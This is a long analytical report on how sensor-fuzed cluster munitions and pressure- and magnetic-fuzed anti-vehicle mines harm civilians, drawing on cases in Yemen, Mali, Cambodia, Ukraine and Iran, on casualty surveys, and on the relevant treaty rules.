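Nobody was hurt in the attack on a quarry belonging to the Amran Cement Factory, north-west of Sanaa. Two journalists investigating an earlier air strike filmed the attack from a roof in a neighbouring village of about 300 families. The nearest military base was more than two kilometres from the quarry, but factory staff said that Houthi forces had been using two or three small huts on the road to it.

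Workers photographed three canisters on a path to the quarry, one with four skeets attached and two with two each. Another unexploded skeet lay separately on the ground. This is the clearest of the four cases, since the photographs document a malfunction and there is no sign that anything hit a civilian. The remnants endangered the workers, who found them the next morning and picked some up.

### Whether a skeet ever picked out a civilian vehicle

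There is no proof that a skeet fired at a civilian vehicle in any of these four attacks. The closest case is hearsay. Several people told Human Rights Watch that they had heard of cluster munitions hitting a military truck with a family inside, on a mountain road near Hajjah, and a local news outlet reported a similar incident on 21 May 2015. If the story is true, the sensors may have identified the truck correctly, but they could not detect the family inside.

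A Saudi spokesman first said that the coalition was not using cluster bombs. In May 2015 Saudi Arabia acknowledged using the CBU-105, but only against armoured vehicles. Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, damaged or intact, at any of the sites it documented, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. In January 2016 the spokesman said the coalition had used the CBU-105 once, near Hajjah, "but not indiscriminately". The United Arab Emirates, which also owned the bombs, denied using any in Yemen.

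The absence of armoured vehicles also limits how much a better sensor could have helped. A skeet that finds no matching target is supposed to explode in the air, and The World reports that Textron's design makes this explosion harmless. That may be true over open desert, but over a village the charge still explodes above people's heads and may send a slug of metal downwards. Even if perfect sensors had rejected every house and farm truck in al-Hayma, each working skeet would still have exploded over the village, so the only reliable protection was to keep the bomb well away.

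### What a 1% failure rate counts

Since 2008, American policy has allowed the export of a cluster munition only if no more than 1% of its submunitions fail to explode "after arming". Human Rights Watch reports that in 2011 the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales said only the CBU-105 and its unguided version, the CBU-97, met this standard. Textron, the manufacturer, spoke of "a clean battlefield".

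At a 1% failure rate, fewer than half of bombs carrying 40 skeets should leave an unexploded one on the ground. The Amran photographs show nine unexploded skeets, the number expected from more than 20 bombs. If all nine came from a single bomb, its failure rate was at least 22%.

The words "after arming" may explain part of the gap. Jenzen-Jones notes that a skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and released it. Eight of the nine skeets at Amran were still attached to their canisters, so they had probably never armed and, under a strict reading of the policy, might not count as failures. The bomb could then comply with the 1% rule and still drop canisters full of explosive on a path that people use every day. Human Rights Watch counts these skeets as failures, which better reflects the danger to people who have to walk past them.

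Evidence of this problem had already emerged in Iraq. Rae McGrath, a mine-clearance specialist, studied CBU-105 remnants around Mosul and found skeets that had failed at several stages, some still attached and others scattered on the ground. He could not calculate a failure rate without knowing how many bombs had fallen there, but he thought it was above 1%, "perhaps substantially so", according to Disarmament Insight's *Hi-Tech Cluster Munitions* (2008).

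Sources disagree about how dangerous a failed skeet is. Textron says in its literature that a skeet becomes inert within minutes of landing. Jeremy Binnie of *IHS Jane's Defence Weekly* told The World that the trigger should stop working after a while, but that clearance teams would still have to be careful. Specialists who had handled unexploded skeets told Jenzen-Jones that the skeets were "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions. McGrath thought it unsafe to assume that a weapon that had already malfunctioned had then disarmed itself properly. He also worried that scavengers might cut into a canister with a hacksaw to get the copper.

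The limited evidence from Yemen so far fits the more optimistic view. People in al-Amar carried a skeet back to their village, and Human Rights Watch reports no injury from it. Two days after the attack there, four people in the village of Baqim, including a 10-year-old boy, were wounded when they picked up unexploded submunitions of a different type, which had no target sensors.

### Conditions of sale

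The same American policy requires buyers to promise to use cluster munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are known to be present or normally live. Saudi Arabia accepted this condition when it bought 1,300 CBU-105s, which then cost about $360,000 each. Dropping them beside al-Amar on market day appears to break that promise, regardless of how the sensors performed.

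Sylvestre said Textron could not be held responsible for misuse: "We're not in the plane dropping the bomb." His argument is reasonable for al-Amar and al-Hayma, where the choice of place mattered more than anything Textron designed, but it is weak for Amran, where the canisters failed regardless of where the pilot aimed.

The American government said it took claims of misuse seriously, but avoided a public judgement. Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts congressman who had helped write the export conditions into law, concluded that the conditions were clearly not enough and wanted to end sales to any country that broke them. Textron no longer sells the bomb. The Pentagon had planned to hold its own forces to the 1% standard after 2018, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it dropped the plan and kept its existing weapons for deterrence in Korea.

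### The treaty exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. By September 2026 it had 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Neither the United States, Saudi Arabia nor Yemen had joined when the coalition dropped the bombs. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition if it meets all five of these conditions:

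1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism for destroying itself.
5. Each has an electronic feature for deactivating itself.

Jenzen-Jones applied the test to five weapons. He judged that all five meet the last three conditions, although he could not confirm self-deactivation for the Russian bomb. Whether a weapon passes therefore depends on the number and weight of its submunitions.

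| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU-105 bomb (US) | 40 | 3.4 kg | No, too many and too light |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | No, too many |
| SMArt 155 shell (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| BONUS shell (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SADARM shell (US) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |

Whether the treaty bans a weapon depends little on how well the weapon distinguishes one vehicle from another. A bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions would be illegal for members of the treaty, although it would have the same sensors as the legal shell. The treaty also doesn't limit how many shells an army may fire, and twenty BONUS shells release as many submunitions as one CBU-105.

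Disarmament Insight's *High tech [cluster] munitions* (2008), by Virgil Wiebe, explains why the number and weight of submunitions matter. More submunitions leave more unexploded ones behind, and small ones are harder to see and more tempting for children to pick up. The ICRC supported a minimum weight so that manufacturers could not get round the treaty by making submunitions smaller.

Some governments had wanted a maximum failure rate instead. According to Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, supporters of a ban objected that test results seldom hold in war, when munitions land on soft soil or get caught in trees. A recent example was the M85, a submunition without target sensors. Its failure rate was supposed to be about 1%, but in combat about 10% of those with a self-destruct device failed to explode.

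McGrath, who also criticised the SMArt and BONUS, argued in 2009 that neither the number nor the weight of submunitions could be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects. He is right that a submunition does not become safe at four kilograms. The limit on numbers is easier to defend, because two shells leave a twentieth as many duds as two bombs with the same failure rate. If somebody aims badly, far fewer submunitions from the shells explode over the wrong place.

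### What "a single target object" protects

The third condition excludes the older kind of submunition, which scatters across a field and explodes wherever it lands. A submunition that engages one object should do less damage to its surroundings. But the treaty uses the term "target object" rather than "military objective", and a bus is also a single object. During the negotiations in Dublin, McGrath asked what would stop a sensor-fuzed weapon from targeting buses, ambulances or trucks if they matched its profile better than nearby military vehicles. The five conditions don't resolve this, since none requires testing against civilian traffic.

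Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, defended the CBU-105 in a reply to Wiebe. He wrote that such weapons seek out military targets, and that commanders who had to give them up would turn to something worse, such as weapons that burn everything within a thousand yards. In his first claim, he assumed what McGrath had questioned. His second claim is stronger and has some support from Iraq. American artillery officers reported that in 2003 they fired 108 SADARM shells and destroyed 48 vehicles, and that commanders asked for these shells in place of massed artillery fire. A few shells were probably less dangerous to people living near those vehicles than a barrage would have been.

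This advantage depends on the vehicle being military. If the only vehicle in the search area is a minibus, a submunition that engages a single object may hit it more reliably than an ordinary shell would. The single-object condition limits how far the damage spreads, but the person firing is still responsible for ensuring that civilians are not driving through the area.

Wiebe argued that a weapon which met all five conditions but caused unacceptable harm might still be illegal, because the exemption covers munitions that have the five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects". In practice, people apply the conditions as a checklist. Even Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, which campaigners against these weapons publish, accepts that the SMArt is not a cluster munition because it meets them.

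### SMArt and BONUS shells in Ukraine

Neither the SMArt nor the BONUS had been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021. Both work much like the CBU-105 on a smaller scale. The SMArt's submunitions combine heat sensors with radar and hang from parachutes. The newer BONUS's submunitions combine heat sensors with a laser and descend quickly on small wings, which makes them less likely to drift in the wind the way the canisters did at al-Hayma.

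Ukrainian forces have used the SMArt, and probably the BONUS, against Russian vehicles since 2022. It is hard to tell from footage which munition was used. Mezha's *SMArt 155 or 155 BONUS* (2022) describes an early video of a strike on a tank that one group of analysts attributed to the SMArt and others to the BONUS. Physical remains are better evidence. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* records a SMArt parachute found near Kreminna in March 2023, and film from that April of SMArt shells inside a Ukrainian howitzer.

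In January 2023 a Russian Telegram channel published photographs of a BONUS submunition from the Donetsk region that had neither engaged a target nor destroyed itself before landing. This shows that the BONUS can fail, but not how often. SMArt's manufacturer cites German army trials that found a very low failure rate for its shell, but there is no public count of how many of either type have failed in Ukraine.

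None of these accounts mentions a civilian casualty. That is somewhat reassuring, because the shells have been in use for several years and the front line has little civilian traffic. But soldiers who publish videos of burning tanks would have little reason to publish one of a burning van. Human Rights Watch cites an annual survey that recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2025. That survey probably would not include a victim of either shell, because the treaty does not class the shells as cluster munitions.

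In late 2022 the German government agreed to spend €97.4 million on restarting production of the electronics for the SMArt shell. StrategyPage's *Artillery* reports an initial German order for 10,000 shells at $81,000 each, which may take five years or more to complete.

Much of the strike footage comes from drones, so Ukrainian gunners can often see what is in the area before they fire. A drone operator who sees a tank alone in a field can make a judgement that the shell's sensors cannot. Nobody is known to have checked the road at al-Amar in Yemen this way, although a drone overhead that morning would have shown a market.

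## Anti-vehicle mines triggered by weight

A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine cannot check the vehicle that will set it off, which may not come for years, whereas Ukrainian gunners can use a drone to check a road before they fire at it. Some anti-vehicle mines have influence fuzes, which need no contact, but the simplest go off when enough weight presses on a plate. Weight is about the crudest target profile a weapon can have, but it seldom produces a sensor error, because a bus that sets off the mine really is heavy enough to match the profile.

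### What presses as hard as a tank

Article 36's example of such a profile was "heavier than 150 kilograms". The mine senses only the part of a vehicle's weight that rests on the wheel crossing it. The table applies the 150-kilogram example to rough, assumed weights.

| Passing over the mine | Total weight | Heaviest load on one wheel or foot | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | 80 kg | 80 kg | No |
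| Loaded two-wheeled donkey cart | 400 kg | 200 kg | Yes |
| Family car | 1,200 kg | 300 kg | Yes |
| Small tractor, two-thirds of its weight on the rear wheels | 1,500 kg | 500 kg | Yes |
| Ambulance | 3,200 kg | 800 kg | Yes |
| Bus, two-thirds of its weight on the rear wheels | 12,000 kg | 4,000 kg | Yes |
| Tank on 12 road wheels | 48,000 kg | 4,000 kg | Yes |

A higher threshold would prevent carts and cars from setting off the mine. But a threshold high enough to exclude a bus would also exclude a tank, because a tank spreads its weight over many wheels and two long tracks. A more accurate sensor would not protect the bus, because it would only measure the bus's weight more exactly.

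Large animals can also set off anti-vehicle mines. *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2015* (Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) recorded three cases involving livestock and lists cows, camels and horses among the animals that can trigger a mine. It was the first of four annual surveys by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) and SIPRI. People on foot are usually too light to trigger a mine, but some die when they try to move one. Two such incidents in 2016, in Somalia and Angola, killed or injured children who had found a mine on the ground.

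### Civilian victims follow civilian traffic

Nobody counts the traffic on mined roads, so we can't directly test whether the civilian share of the vehicles hit follows the civilian share of the traffic. But if it does, civilians should make up a larger share of casualties (people killed or injured) after a war, when fewer military vehicles are on the roads. Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues (2017), in *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2016*, found that civilians made up 87% of that year's casualties where the fighting had ended and 40% where it had not. The 87% is based on only 52 people, and the gap was much narrower in 2015, at 73% against 62%, but the civilian share was higher where the fighting had ended in both years.

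In Mali, all the incidents recorded in 2015 were in two northern regions, Kidal and Gao. By 2018 the war had spread to the more densely populated centre, which had 23 of that year's 52 incidents (Hofmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2019, *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018*). Those 23 accounted for 85% of the civilian casualties, while all 47 casualties among United Nations peacekeepers were in the north.

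The number of incidents seems to depend more on traffic than on the number of mines. In the disputed territory of Western Sahara, anti-vehicle mines are especially dense east of the Berm, a 1,700-mile sand wall that Morocco built. Yet Hofmann and colleagues report that a large majority of the incidents with a known location happened west of it. Heavier traffic in the west could explain this, but so could better reporting.

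An army can reduce the danger to civilians by mining only places where civilians rarely drive. In the war zone of eastern Ukraine, civilians made up between 27% and 38% of casualties from anti-vehicle mines in each year from 2015 to 2018, well below the share in most other countries with many incidents. The most likely reason is that much of the traffic was military, since the mines there were no better at distinguishing tanks from other vehicles.

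### The bus near N'Tillit

In April 2015 a civilian bus set off a mine near the village of N'Tillit, 45 kilometres from the Malian city of Gao. The explosion killed four people and injured 28, all civilians. Bjertén-Günther and colleagues called the device an anti-vehicle mine in their survey for 2015, but only a suspected one in their survey for 2016. They did not identify the type of mine or mention warning signs on the road in either survey.

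Civilian vehicles set off only three of the 24 mines recorded in Mali that year, but civilians were half of the casualties, mostly because of this one bus. So civilians can make up a much larger share of the people hit than of the traffic if they travel in full buses and soldiers travel a few to a vehicle.

Armour widens the gap further. Peacekeepers and foreign soldiers drove over 20 of the 24 mines in armoured vehicles. The explosions injured 38 of them and killed none, so all seven people killed by these mines in Mali that year were civilians. *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2017* (Asylbek Kyzy, Hofmann and colleagues, 2018) found that, worldwide, 40% of the casualties in incidents with civilian vehicles died, compared with 23% in incidents with all other vehicles. In 2018 the figures were 48% and 32%.

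In the worst incident of 2016, a minibus in the Donetsk region of Ukraine hit a suspected anti-vehicle mine, which killed or injured 15 civilians. Farm work caused four of the 18 incidents recorded in Ukraine in 2018.

### The army leaves and the mine stays

A purely mechanical mine has no battery to run down, so it can outlast the war by decades. The chance that a mine is still waiting after n vehicles have passed is

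(1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that any one vehicle puts a wheel on it. Suppose that q is 1% and that an army lays 100 mines along farm tracks. During the fighting, 40 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones pass each mine. Afterwards a farmer drives past each remaining mine ten times a year for 20 years.

| What happens to the 100 mines | Number |
|---|---|
| Hit a military vehicle during the fighting | 32 |
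| Hit a civilian vehicle during the fighting | 8 |
| Hit a civilian vehicle in the next 20 years | 52 |
| Still live after 20 years | 8 |

Civilians accounted for a fifth of wartime traffic but about two-thirds of the vehicles hit. Mines that no tank hits during the war stay in the ground, where farmers can set them off afterward, so a minefield that the enemy avoided can be worse for civilians than one that the enemy drove into.

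In Cambodia in 2015, after more than two decades of survey and clearance, anti-vehicle mines killed or injured 17 people, all of them civilians. Farm machinery set off 16 of the 18 mines. Many farmers use a small tractor called a rotavator, which pulls a plough in the field and a trailer on the road. The incidents peaked in May and June and stopped from July to September, mainly because planting had ended, according to Bjertén-Günther and colleagues. Drivers often survive, because the back wheels tend to set off the mine and the driver sits well in front of them.

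They also point out that tractors set off mines that traditional farming had not. A family may work a field by hand for 20 years and reasonably conclude that it is safe, when nothing heavy enough to trigger the mine has passed over it. As farmers get richer and buy machines, more of their work puts enough weight on the ground to set off a mine.

A gold rush brought new traffic to northern Chad. Libya occupied a strip of the north from 1973 to 1994, and its forces left large numbers of mines. Prospectors usually travel 10 to 20 to a vehicle. In 2017, nine incidents killed or injured 47 people, up from seven people in each of the two previous years. Nearly two-thirds of the 47 were gold miners, and Asylbek Kyzy and colleagues found that 98% were civilians.

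In 2016, a dump truck set off an anti-vehicle mine during road construction in South Korea, killing the driver. It was the country's first recorded incident in at least four years. The driver was working in the Civilian Control Zone, a restricted belt beside the DMZ, at a site that teams had already cleared once. Armies laid mines in this borderland during the Korean War, in the 1960s, and in 1978 and 1988. Many of the mined areas have no signs.

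### How GICHD and SIPRI counted the incidents

The four surveys are the most detailed public record of what anti-vehicle mines do to people, but they end in 2018.

| Year | Incidents | Casualties | Civilian share, as published | Civilian share where status is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 178 | 598 | 60% | 63% |
| 2016 | 181 | 423 | 46% | 48% |
| 2017 | 169 | 487 | 51% | 56% |
| 2018 | 199 | 569 | 53% | 53% |

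The published civilian shares are not quite comparable across years. For the first three years they are shares of all casualties, but the 2018 figure leaves out 140 people, many of them in Yemen, whose status nobody recorded. The civilian share in 2018 could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 140 were civilians, to 65%, if all of them were. The apparent rise from 2017 to 2018 is therefore very weak evidence of a real increase.

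A single explosion can also noticeably raise the annual total. The one that hit a bus near N'Tillit accounted for 5% of the world's recorded casualties in 2015, and four incidents in Mali caused 79 of the 569 casualties in 2018.

The researchers took most of their cases from national mine agencies and clearance organisations, and searched the press in up to eight languages for the rest. They accepted a press report if it named an anti-vehicle mine or if the incident looked like one, for example because a vehicle had blown up on a road outside a city and several people were hurt. They tried to exclude bombs set off by remote control or timer, but a reporter who arrives hours later may not know the difference, so some of these "suspected" cases were probably something else. Suspected cases made up 62 of the 199 incidents in 2018.

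Homemade mines add to the uncertainty. The surveys covered only factory-made mines until 2018, when they began to include improvised ones if a mine-clearance organisation had reported them as anti-vehicle mines. In 85 of that year's incidents, the organisations confirmed an anti-vehicle mine but could not say whether a factory or an armed group had made it. They knew or could guess the model in only 30. The figures must therefore include some mines with influence fuzes, but the number is unknown.

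The law adds to the confusion because it defines an anti-personnel mine by whether a person can set it off. In September 2025 an explosive device killed all five members of a refugee family from Burkina Faso as they travelled by donkey cart near Tonloni in Togo. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts the device as an improvised anti-personnel mine and reports that the armed group JNIM allegedly planted it. Because the victims were in a vehicle, a different survey might have classed the mine as anti-vehicle.

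Many other incidents are never counted. Some governments release nothing, and researchers often cannot enter areas where people are fighting. Clearance programmes that lose their funding stop sending reports. In Yemen the surveys found 139 casualties in the three years to 2017, mostly through the press, and 142 in 2018 alone. That year the country's mine agency reported 129 casualties from a single governorate, Taiz, where it could collect data. If those people are among the 142, the surveys recorded only 13 casualties in the rest of the country, which has mines in many other places. Bjertén-Günther and colleagues thought the true worldwide total was likely to be significantly higher than the recorded one, and the figures from Yemen are consistent with that.

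Landmine Monitor counted 488 anti-vehicle mine casualties in 2017, one more than GICHD and SIPRI. Landmine Monitor also supplied data to the GICHD and SIPRI survey, so the counts were not independent and could have missed the same people.

### Casualties since 2023

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024) attributes 291 casualties in 2023 to anti-vehicle mines. That is lower than any of the four GICHD and SIPRI totals, but it doesn't show that the roads became safer. Landmine Monitor counts improvised mines separately, and they caused 2,071 casualties that year, some of whom were surely in vehicles.

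Later totals combine all types of mines with other explosives left over from war, so they show the overall trend but not how many casualties anti-vehicle mines caused. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) gives at least 6,279 casualties for 2024, and civilians made up 90% of those whose status was known. The 2026 edition counts 6,929 for 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria, where traffic returned before clearance teams could finish, had one of the sharpest increases, of more than 50% to 1,602. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the report, attributed the increase to people going home after the fall of the Assad government.

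Ukraine may be heading the same way on a larger scale. In February 2026, the country's demining platform estimated that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of its territory (ReliefWeb, *Landmines*, 2026). Much of this land may turn out to be clean, and Ukraine has already returned about 42,000 square kilometres to use. But Gary Toombs, a clearance specialist at the charity Humanity & Inclusion, says that armies there have laid anti-vehicle mines much closer together than he would normally expect. In the earlier formula, this raises the chance of hitting a mine on each trip across a field.

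The recorded toll in Ukraine is so far small for such a large area, perhaps partly because fighting and occupation still keep farmers off much of the land. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 293 people there in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor. Landmine Monitor also describes farmers in Mykolaiv, in the south, who have had to return to their fields despite heavy contamination. If the rest of the front-line regions reopen before clearance teams reach them, the number of tractors on mined land will rise quickly.

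### What armies gain, and what protects drivers

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and many armies consider them indispensable. A minefield makes an armoured column stop, clear a lane or take another route, perhaps one that the defender's guns already cover. It works day and night and needs very few soldiers, which matters most to a country with a long border and a larger neighbour. Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. A mine that wrecks a tank's tracks stops the tank even if the crew is unhurt, so the survival of the peacekeepers in Mali does not show that these mines are ineffective.

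However, these mines can harm civilians even when there is no enemy to stop, and so no military benefit. The usual remedies are to keep civilians away or to clear the mines after the fighting ends. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, requires its members to record where they lay mines and to take feasible precautions, such as fences, signs and warnings.

Signs can work only if drivers have another route. In Afghanistan in 2016, bombs blocked some of the main roads, and Bjertén-Günther and colleagues suggest that local people may have turned onto side roads littered with anti-vehicle mines. A sign could have helped people fleeing the fighting, who did not know where the mines were, but it would have helped less on a road that people knew was mined and had to use anyway. The published totals don't separate marked minefields from unmarked ones, so it is impossible to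 say how many lives fences and signs have saved.

Anti-vehicle mines can injure civilians even where people know about the danger and a path has been cleared. In February 2019 a contractor for the Norwegian Refugee Council was taking high-energy biscuits to four schools with 1,717 pupils in Yemen's Lahij governorate. The road was mined, and the national mine agency had cleared a narrow path along it so that people could reach the villages. The vehicle left the path and hit an anti-vehicle mine, which injured two of the contractor's employees. The Council temporarily suspended its work while it investigated. Hofmann and colleagues do not say why the driver left the path or whether its edge was marked. A wider cleared path would probably have prevented the explosion.

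Records help clearance teams find mines, but they may not exist, and the mines may have been moved. Between 2005 and 2010, people dug up mines in northern Chad and sold them on to Libya and Niger, where a Libyan army map of the original minefield would not help find them. Clearance is also dangerous. Seven of the 11 incidents that the surveys recorded in Iran in 2016 happened while teams were clearing mines from the war with Iraq, which had ended 28 years earlier.

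Clearance seems to reduce casualties over time. In Cambodia, anti-vehicle mine casualties fell from 17 in 2015 to 3 in 2017, then rose to 6 in 2018. The numbers are small, and teaching people about the danger may also have contributed to the decline, but casualties from all mines and leftover explosives there fell over the same period.

The remaining option is a mine that destroys itself or stops working after a set time. In the example of the 100 mines on farm tracks, mines that expired when the fighting ended would cut the number of civilian vehicles hit from 60 to 8. If a tenth of the surviving mines failed to expire, as some submunitions have failed to destroy themselves, the number would be about 13. That would still be a far greater reduction than any change to the weight threshold could achieve. A time limit would have saved the gold miners in Chad and the truck driver in South Korea.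 It might not have saved the passengers near N'Tillit, because Mali was still at war and somebody could have laid that mine the week before.

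## Anti-vehicle mines triggered by magnetism in Ukraine and Iran

The Russian PTM-3 and the American BLU-91/B, two anti-vehicle mines found in civilian areas in 2025 and 2026, have the kind of time limit that would have saved the gold miners in Chad. Aircraft or drones scatter them over the ground. They have a magnetic influence fuze instead of a pressure plate, so a vehicle can set one off without touching it. A person who picks one up can also set it off, despite being too light to trigger most anti-vehicle mines that respond to weight.

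### How a magnetic fuze reacts to metal and to movement

The Earth's magnetic field is weak but steady, and a large steel object distorts it. A magnetic fuze measures the field around the mine and sets off the charge when a change in the field matches its target profile.

The size of the change depends on the distance as well as the vehicle. Beyond a few metres it falls roughly with the cube of the distance:

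change in reading ∝ magnetic strength of the vehicle / distance³

A van with an eighth of a tank's magnetic strength therefore produces the same change at half the distance, so a fuze that relied only on the size of the change could not tell the van from a tank twice as far away. A fuze that also used the way the reading rises and falls might do better, but Ukraine's National Police warned, in a statement carried by prm.ua, that the PTM-3 reacts to vehicles of any type.

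Because of the same relationship, a more sensitive sensor can endanger more people. If engineers made the sensor eight times as sensitive, the van would set off the mine from twice as far away, and the area in which driving was dangerous would be four times as large. Smaller metal objects, such as a bicycle or a spade, might also set off the mine. More civilians would therefore match the target profile, even though the sensor measured more finely.

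A magnetic sensor also reacts when the mine moves, because turning it changes its angle to the Earth's magnetic field. A tilt of 10 degrees can change the reading in one direction by about a sixth of the field's full strength, usually more than a car several metres away would. Picking up the mine can therefore produce a signal like that of a passing vehicle. Police in Ukraine's Sumy region say the slightest movement can set off a PTM-3, so bomb disposal teams blow it up where it lies, according to Ukrinform's *Anti-tank mines from downed Russian drone destroyed in Sumy region*.

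### Mines dropped by Russian drones

In August 2025 Ukraine's National Police warned that Russia had begun fitting PTM-3 mine dispensers to its Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly to a target and explode there. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians warned about new threat from Russian Shahed drones* (2025) reports that police had found a Shahed in the Sumy region with dispensers under its wings. The consultancy Armament Research Services wrote in an August 2026 entry in the Open Source Munitions Portal that the drones eject the mines on the way to their main target.

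The police warned that the mines could land on roads, field tracks and farmland. Drivers and farmers face much the same danger as from pressure mines, except that these mines arrive overnight and far from the front line. UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) reports that drones threaten farming and recovery work long after the fighting ends. In it, the United Nations mine action adviser Paul Heslop calls the battlespace "a lot deeper, a lot wider and a lot more lethal".

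Railway workers are at risk too. On 18 January 2026, a station employee in western Ukraine's Rivne region noticed suspicious objects near the tracks. Specialists walked about three kilometres along the line to reach them, identified two PTM-3s and destroyed them on the spot (RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones drop explosives near railway tracks in Rivne region*). According to a preliminary police finding, Shahed drones had dropped them.

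Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio technology who posts as "Flash", made the best-known claim about the railways. He wrote that about half of the drones that attacked the Kovel–Kyiv line over several days carried magnetic mines and dropped them into the snow. OSINTukraine's *Russian forces hit Ukraine with Shahed drones carrying magnetic mines* (2026) and 112.ua's *Russia drops magnetic mines from 'Shaheds'* both repeat his figure, so they don't confirm it independently. The Rivne find supports the general claim that drones were dropping mines near railways, but two mines are too few to estimate what share of the drones carried them.

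Beskrestnov also believes that Russia often drops the mines near where a drone will crash, so that police cars and fire engines drive onto them. Levytska (2026), in *Russian Shahed drones drop anti-tank mines which are not visible*, quotes him as saying that deep snow had made the tactic more common because it hid the mines. If he is right, the intended victims include emergency workers, whom the law protects. But mines near a crash site don't prove that purpose, since a drone that releases its mines late in flight would leave them there anyway.

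None of these accounts of the railway attacks names anyone a PTM-3 killed or injured. That is weak evidence about the number of victims, because police and Beskrestnov were warning people about the mines, not counting casualties. The accounts also include no Russian explanation. Russia could argue, in some cases correctly, that a line carrying troops and weapons is a lawful target, but a magnetic fuze cannot distinguish a military train from a passenger train, or an army lorry from a track repair crew's.

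Some mines have also become more dangerous to people on foot. *PTM-3 with Additional Sensors* (2025), by the munitions-tracking company Fenix Insight, describes drone-dropped PTM-3s in Ukraine with added sensors that react when somebody handles or uncovers the mine. In April 2026 the company reported a new Russian drone-dropped mine meant for both vehicles and people (*Russian combined effect UAV-dropped mine* (2026)). Some of both types were wrapped in cloth, so a farmer might not recognise them as mines. According to RBC-Ukraine, the governor of the Sumy region has warned about explosives in small, light bags that pressure or proximity can trigger.

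### The mines at Kafari

On 26 March 2026, about a month into the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Iranian media published photographs of metal objects a little larger than tuna cans. The objects lay in Kafari, a village near the southern city of Shiraz. Three weapons specialists told Bellingcat (2026), a group that investigates conflicts using public images and data, that they were BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. These mines are part of an American system called Gator, whose bombs open in the air and scatter dozens of mines.

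The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post report, cites four experts who reached the same conclusion. Some of the mines still had a square fitting found only on the air-dropped version. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the system, and Bellingcat found no record of transfers to Israel. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) also lists the mine as a BLU-91/B, but one of Bellingcat's three specialists runs the consultancy that wrote the entry, so the listing adds little independent support.

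American use of the mines best explains the evidence, though the United States has not confirmed it. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines*, and the Pentagon had not answered Bellingcat when it published. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) mention in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* that Iran could have planted real mines or copies for propaganda, but they think it unlikely that Iran had access to real ones.

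The number of deaths is much less certain than the type of mine.

| Account | Deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least one, with others injured | A Telegram post by Iran's state news agency |
| Bellingcat, on social media | At least two | Local reports |
| Bellingcat's full report | Several | Iranian media |
| CBS News | Several | Iranian state television |
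| Altman and colleagues | Several | The Iranian news agency Tasnim |

Most or all of these figures probably come from a few Iranian reports, so the five accounts don't independently confirm one another. The most specific evidence is about one man. Witnesses told Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist who visited the village, that a 31-year-old father had died there, and Lascaris photographed a bloodstain. Iranian government representatives accompanied him, which may have affected what people told him. Bellingcat mentions local reports that a man, probably the same one, was killed when he picked up a mine near his car.

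If so, handling set off the mine, and it did not mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. The BLU-91/B has no separate anti-handling device, but its magnetic sensor can react when somebody turns the mine. A fuze that could perfectly distinguish Iranian missile launchers from family cars might still have killed this man, unless it could also detect that the mine itself was moving. Tasnim said that the objects explode "after being opened", which also describes handling, although no independent evidence supports that detail.

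### Why anyone would mine a village

Iran keeps ballistic missiles in underground bases near Shiraz and moves them on large lorries, which can hide elsewhere and return to launch. Specialists who spoke to Bellingcat and the Washington Post think the mines could have kept these lorries from reaching or leaving the bases. The mines could also have stopped excavators from reopening entrances that bombs had buried. Altman and colleagues consider this militarily valuable because Iran was still firing missiles after weeks of bombing.

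They add that the bases have large closed perimeters, so mines inside them would endanger far fewer civilians than mines on ordinary roads. That seems right, but the photographed mines were in a village. Bellingcat located some of them about two kilometres from the reported entrance to one base. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the distance at about three miles (nearly five kilometres) from a missile site, perhaps because it measured to a different site.

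Both distances are too great for a bomb that opened in the right place above a base entrance. A Gator minefield measures about 200 by 650 metres, so if its centre were at the entrance, the far end would be only 325 metres away. Either the aircraft was mining something closer to Kafari, such as a road that launchers used, or the bomb opened well away from its target, an error that a more selective fuze would not correct.

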